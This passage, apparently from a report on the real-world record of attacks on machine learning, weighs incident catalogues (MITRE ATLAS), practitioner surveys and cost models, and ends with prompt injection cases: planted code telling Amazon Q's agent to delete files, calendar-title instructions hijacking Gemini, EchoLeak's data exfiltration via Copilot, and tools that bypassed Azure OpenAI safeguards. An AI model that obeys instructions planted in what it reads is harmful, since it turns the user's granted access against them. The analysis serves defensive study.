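P(backdoor, given no find) = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor before anyone searches it. If the search would catch 80% of backdoors, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.2%. If it would catch only 10%, the probability falls only to 0.9%. These values are invented, but 10% is probably closer to the truth for most public models, because nobody has published a search of parameters on anything like the scale of the scans for malicious code, and existing methods work best on small models with fixed triggers. The absence of a public case is fair evidence that crude backdoors aren't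 common in the most popular models, which millions of people use and many researchers study. It is very weak evidence about careful backdoors with rare triggers, or about the millions of models that hardly anyone has examined.

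## What incident databases and surveys show, and why attackers choose as they do

Most known attacks on machine learning were discovered one at a time, through a victim's published report or a researcher's investigation. Such cases can't show how common an attack is. Catalogues of incidents and surveys of practitioners are broader, but both include some things that few people would call an attack on a model.

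### MITRE's catalogue

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE opened the current website in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The catalogue had 33 by September 2025 and has 68 in version 2026.07 of its data (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026).

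MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer break-ins, but ATLAS accepts more kinds of evidence. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". MITRE's *ATLAS* also draws on security teams' demonstrations and on "the state of the possible from academic research", so it can include techniques that no criminal has ever used.

Two labels help to separate the possible from the actual. Each case study is either an "incident" or an "exercise", and since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

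- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

Many of the techniques are only preparation for an attack. Downloading public models and datasets is labeled "Realized", for example, and reading conference papers is labeled "Feasible". The "Realized" label also requires only that an attacker used the technique, not that it worked, so the number of "Realized" techniques doesn't show how many predicted attack types have come true.

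Most of the case studies are exercises, although CyberDefenders describes them as "real attacks on real systems". Of the 52 most recent, which go back to March 2023, MITRE labels 39 as exercises and 13 as incidents. The table sorts these 52 by main technique. Choosing the main technique takes some judgement, because MITRE lists several for most cases.

| Main technique | Incidents | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
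| Evasion | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 26 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 0 |
| Getting round a model's safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 0 | 1 |
| Backdoors and other changes to parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Membership inference and training-data extraction | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious or fake software and model files | 2 | 5 |
| Stolen or exposed accounts, computers and files | 2 | 4 |
| Malware that uses an AI service as a tool | 2 | 1 |
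| Total | 13 | 39 |

(The 26 exercises include a few in which researchers typed the instructions in themselves, and one in which they put them in a model's chat template. The older case studies include Tay, the Shanghai tax fraud and the ransomware variants on VirusTotal.)

The last three rows contain six of the 13 incidents, and none of them needed a weakness in a model. In one, intruders took over computers that their owners had left open to the internet without a login. The computers were running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. In another, somebody published a fake connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, he released a version that sent him a copy of every email.

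The best-documented evasion in the table is a benefit fraud. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under other people's names. He made fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie he sent to the verification company ID.me. He received at least $3.4 million, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but ID.me was wrong to accept the fake licence.

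Neither of the two prompt injection incidents caused damage. One is Skynet, the half-finished program that Check Point found. The other happened in July 2025, when somebody used a poorly restricted access key to add code to Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers. The code was meant to start an AI agent on the user's computer and tell it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July and noticed the change six days later, but the code contained a syntax error and never ran.

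### How a case gets into the catalogue

Anyone can propose a case study to MITRE ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a simpler submission process, monthly releases and more than 20 new case studies from a project with 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Fujitsu and several banks.

This process favours demonstrations, because security researchers want people to read about their findings and a catalogue entry helps, while victims often have reasons to keep quiet. One blog, Embrace the Red, accounts for five of the 39 exercises, and Microsoft and Fujitsu have both contributed to the project and carried out exercises that appear in it. The process also favours new kinds of attack over common ones, since nobody submits another routine spam message with a reworded advertisement.

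Each case also counts once, whatever its size. Anthropic's February report of 16 million exchanges is one incident, and so is Skynet, which has no known victim. The ratio of three exercises to one incident therefore reflects what people write up, not the share of attacks that are real. The absence of some attacks is better evidence, because security companies have looked hard for hostile cases to publish. The 52 recent entries include no incident of data poisoning, a backdoor in a model's parameters or membership inference.

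MITRE can also overstate what an attack achieved. It writes that the broken ransomware files on VirusTotal "poisoned the dataset" that models use to recognise that ransomware family, but it doesn't name any model that became worse.

### What 139 practitioners had seen

A survey can reach victims who would never submit a case study. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people who work with AI whether they had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems and, if so, what had happened. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of those had seen it more than four times.

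| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An attack on the learning itself | 5 |
| Another security problem, such as theft of computing power | 4 |

Only five replies, or 3.6% of all participants, described the attacks that researchers had forecast. Two of them described the errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. The other three described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system, the sabotaged labelling, and the vague report of retrained systems. Someone who read only the 17.3% figure would overestimate the number of such attacks about fivefold, or eightfold if the two doubtful cases are excluded.

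The survey also missed some attacks. When Grosse and colleagues asked about membership inference, one participant described users who tested comments to see which ones triggered a spam and abuse filter, then told others how to get past it. This is evasion, but it isn't among the five. People who run such filters may see so much evasion that they don't think of it as an attack on AI.

To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers included a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Ratings of concern are therefore weak evidence that an attack has happened.

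Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a software toolkit that defends models against attacks. Their 3.6% is therefore not an estimate for industry as a whole. But more than a quarter of the participants knew something about attacks on machine learning, so they should have been better than most at recognising one.

In a later study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and others surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their systems with what researchers assume about the six most studied attacks. Every assumed situation existed somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that real ones would seldom have.

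In Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 security leaders, 32% reported attacks on AI applications through the application's prompt. That is nine times the rate in Grosse and colleagues' survey, which took place before ChatGPT came out. The surveys can't show how much more common attacks became, because Gartner asked security leaders about their organisations, whereas Grosse and colleagues asked individuals what they had seen and then checked the descriptions.

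"Attack" is also a broad term when the target is a chatbot. If a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and give him a discount, and it refuses, some security leaders would report an attack and others wouldn't. If such failed attempts count, almost every company with a public chatbot has probably had one, and 32% looks low. Without a description of each case, we can't tell how many of the reported attacks were hostile or how many worked.

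### Reasons to discount a "real-world" case

In 2023, Raff and colleagues took a stricter view of eight supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and applied six objections to them. Three concern whether anything hostile happened. The attack may have taken place only in an academic experiment, researchers may have carried it out on a real product without malice, or somebody may have reported a weakness that the owner then fixed.

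The other three concern whether the attack matters. The attacker may have had an easier way to the same goal, the attack may not have served his goal, or the defender could have stopped it without changing the model. For example, a patterned sticker on a hat can hide the wearer from face recognition, but Raff and colleagues point out that a person who wants to go unnoticed gains little from wearing a conspicuous sticker on his forehead.

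The test is useful, but it mixes the question of whether an attack really happened with the question of whether another defence would have worked better. Their only objection to the Shanghai tax fraud is that the tax office could have used a better identity check, such as registration in person. That may be right, but the fraud was still a real attack that made money. Only Bing's use of Google's results survives all six objections, although it is doubtful that Microsoft copied a model or acted with hostile intent. They also left out attacks that relied entirely on human effort, which excluded the attack on Tay, probably the most famous attack on a learning system.

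### When a hardened model is worth using

Raff and colleagues were mainly asking whether companies should "harden" their models, which means training them to resist hostile inputs. A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are hostile, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. They assume that every hostile input fools the normal model, while the hardened one does equally well on hostile and honest inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when

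(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

The left side is the error rate of the normal model, which gets a share 1 − A of the honest inputs and all the hostile ones wrong. The right side is the hardened model's error rate. The equation simplifies to z = A × p. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, the hardened model is worth using only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points.

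The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic. A bank that wrongly approves an honest customer's loan may get the money back, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If a hostile error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

For a normal model that is 95% accurate, the hardened model must reach the following accuracy.

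| Share of hostile inputs | Hostile errors cost the same | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.91% | 94.06% |

In the top right corner, the hardened model could be wrong more than half the time and still save money. With one hostile input in 10,000, even a hundredfold difference in cost barely justifies losing one point of accuracy. The answer depends on the share of inputs that are hostile, p, and the difference in cost, and few companies have measured these. The calculation also treats p as fixed, but a fraudster who finds an input that works will send it again, so p rises once the model has a known weakness.

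Raff and colleagues estimate that hardening a model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. They advise most companies against it, except governments, banks and firms whose models go into other people's products. This is sound advice for most of the cases they reviewed, since an in-person identity check would have stopped the tax fraud, and hardening would not have helped ID.me recognise a forged licence.

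### How their own forecasts did

Raff and colleagues also estimated how likely each attack was. They called evasion "realistic", and the record supports them. They put the probability of poisoning at about zero, which was too low for any service that learns from the public, since Google had already described spammers' attempts to retrain Gmail's filter. They thought an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would have better options. The experiment with 250 documents weakens this argument, though nobody has shown a hostile actor using that method on a language model.

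They called attacks on private data "solvable" because differential privacy offers a proven defence. No known attack contradicts that claim, but differential privacy can't explain the lack of known attacks, because many developers have avoided using it due to the loss of accuracy.

Raff and colleagues were most clearly wrong about model stealing. They asked, "Wouldn't it be easier to just build their own version?" and added that a copy could only be as good as the original or worse. They treated building and copying as alternatives, but the distillation campaigns have since shown that companies able to build a good model may also want answers from another company's model. The Chinese laboratories did both, and used the copied answers as one ingredient among many.

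Raff and colleagues made a similar mistake about machine translation when they objected that copying a service with more than 100 languages would take over 5,000 attacks like the one by Wallace and colleagues, which copied only a few language pairs. A thief doesn't need every pair, and would gain most from languages like Nepali that have no good free system. The distillers were also selective, concentrating on coding and tool use.

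Raff and colleagues considered attacks that need full knowledge of a model "impractical", since the attacker would have to break in first. Many products are now built on open-weight models, whose parameters an attacker can download without breaking in. Raff and colleagues also expected that as companies improved their ordinary security, attacking the model would eventually become the easiest way in. They gave no date, so this forecast is hard to score.

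### Do attackers take the cheapest route?

These forecasts are based on the idea that attackers choose the easiest way to reach their goal, and much of the record fits. Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers blur logos rather than compute gradients. Malware writers can disguise a file with widely available packing software, which Raff and colleagues consider easier than designing an input to fool a classifier. They also argue that someone who can secretly alter a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer could more easily alter the patient's record.

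Criminals who only want to use a model don't need to copy it if they can steal access and leave someone else with the bill. Since 2024, criminals have used stolen cloud credentials to run other people's language models and sell access to them. MITRE reports an estimate by the security company Sysdig that the victim's bill for one Claude model could reach $46,000 a day in the worst case.

Distillation also fits this explanation, since the laboratories could buy answers at a steep discount. But Raff and colleagues reasoned from cost that stealing a model would rarely make sense, and after the campaigns became public, the same reasoning explained why it did. Because cost can explain either outcome, it can't predict which will happen unless somebody has measured the costs beforehand.

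The Amazon Q case doesn't fit well with the idea that attackers choose the easiest method. The intruder had already got his own code into software that programmers would install. He could have written commands to delete their files, which would have been simpler and more reliable than starting an AI agent and asking it to do so. Perhaps he wanted to embarrass Amazon by misusing its agent. The doctored files that disrupted antivirus products in 2013 are also hard to explain this way, because nobody knows what the attacker gained from months of work.

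In pranks and protests, the attack is itself the goal. The users who corrupted Tay had no simpler way to make Microsoft's chatbot abusive, and an artist who uses Nightshade wants to spoil a model's training. These attackers did take the easiest route to their goal, but that doesn't explain their choice. Some attackers also seem to be experimenting. A malware author may add a comment addressed to an AI scanner without any evidence that it works, because it takes only minutes to write.

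The explanation is most useful for predicting which attacks criminals won't use. They will mostly avoid an attack that takes expert work if a simpler one achieves the same thing. That can change as expert work takes less effort. An AI agent built, uploaded and tested the fake Llama model of November 2026, and attacks that were too laborious for criminals in 2020 may become practical.

### Attacks that leave traces

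Evasion could fill the public record because it takes few resources or because it is easy to see, and these explanations are hard to tell apart. Evasion is visible because the attack has to deliver something. Spam arrives in an inbox, a phishing page sits at a public address, and malware ends up in a collection of samples, where anyone can examine it later. A successful attack also often leaves a victim with a reason to complain.

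Membership inference delivers nothing to the victim. If an insurer used it and then refused a customer, the customer would have no reason to suspect a hospital's model. Even when someone triggers a backdoor, the result may look like one more mistake. Three things must happen before the public hears of an attack:

P(public) = P(noticed) × P(recognised as an attack) × P(published)

As an invented example, suppose victims notice 90% of evasion attacks, recognise half of those as attacks and publish a fifth of the ones they recognise. Then 9 in every 100 evasion attacks become public. If victims notice only 1% of membership inference attacks and the other two rates are the same, 1 in 1,000 becomes public. Hundreds of membership inference attacks could then happen without any becoming public.

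An attack may be missing from incident records because attackers don't use it or because nobody notices it. Attacks with altered road signs would be obvious, so their absence suggests that attackers don't want to use them or have easier options. Backdoors and membership inference are harder to notice, so their absence could have either cause.

More attacks also come to light when people look for them. Distillation was nearly invisible to outsiders until American companies searched their logs and had a political reason to publish the results. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in Anthropic's later counts. Surveys have the same problem, because practitioners can't report attacks that nobody noticed.

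### What the early lists left out

Prompt injection is the largest gap in the forecasts of 2006 to 2020, and it accounts for two thirds of the recent exercises in MITRE's catalogue. The omission is understandable because forecasters had in mind models that took an email or a picture and returned a label or a score. An attacker could make such a model return the wrong label, but couldn't give it instructions, because it wasn't built to follow them.

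A language model follows instructions, including some that strangers put in the material it reads. If an assistant that summarises a user's inbox can also send messages or open files, anyone who emails the user may be able to make it do so. A successful prompt injection can make the assistant do anything the user has allowed it to do, whereas a successful evasion attack, the closest match on the early lists, produces only one wrong classification.

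MITRE describes an exercise in which researchers at SafeBreach hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini read the title when the victim asked about upcoming events, and followed the instructions after the victim later replied with something as harmless as "thanks". The researchers used this to delete appointments, switch on a boiler and stream video from the victim's phone. In EchoLeak, another demonstration, a single email made Microsoft's Copilot gather private company data and send it out, without the victim opening the email or clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the fault and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

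In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested the attack on strangers. He published an add-on for the AI agent ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw. Hidden instructions in the add-on made the agent contact his server. Sixteen people downloaded and ran the add-on within eight hours. O'Reilly could have taken over their computers but only showed them a warning, so this was a demonstration.

Prompt injection seems to meet both conditions for an attack that criminals would adopt. An attacker needs little more than the ability to write a sentence, and can reach email, files and money. Yet neither of the incidents in MITRE's catalogue worked. Criminals may still find it easier to steal a password, or some attacks may succeed unnoticed, for example when an assistant forwards a document without its owner's knowledge.

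The early lists also had no obvious place for attacks on a model's restrictions, since the models of 2006 had none. From 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used exposed customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and built tools that bypassed the safeguards. It supplied the tools to users who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Most of the people harmed were neither owners nor users of the model. Microsoft sued the group.
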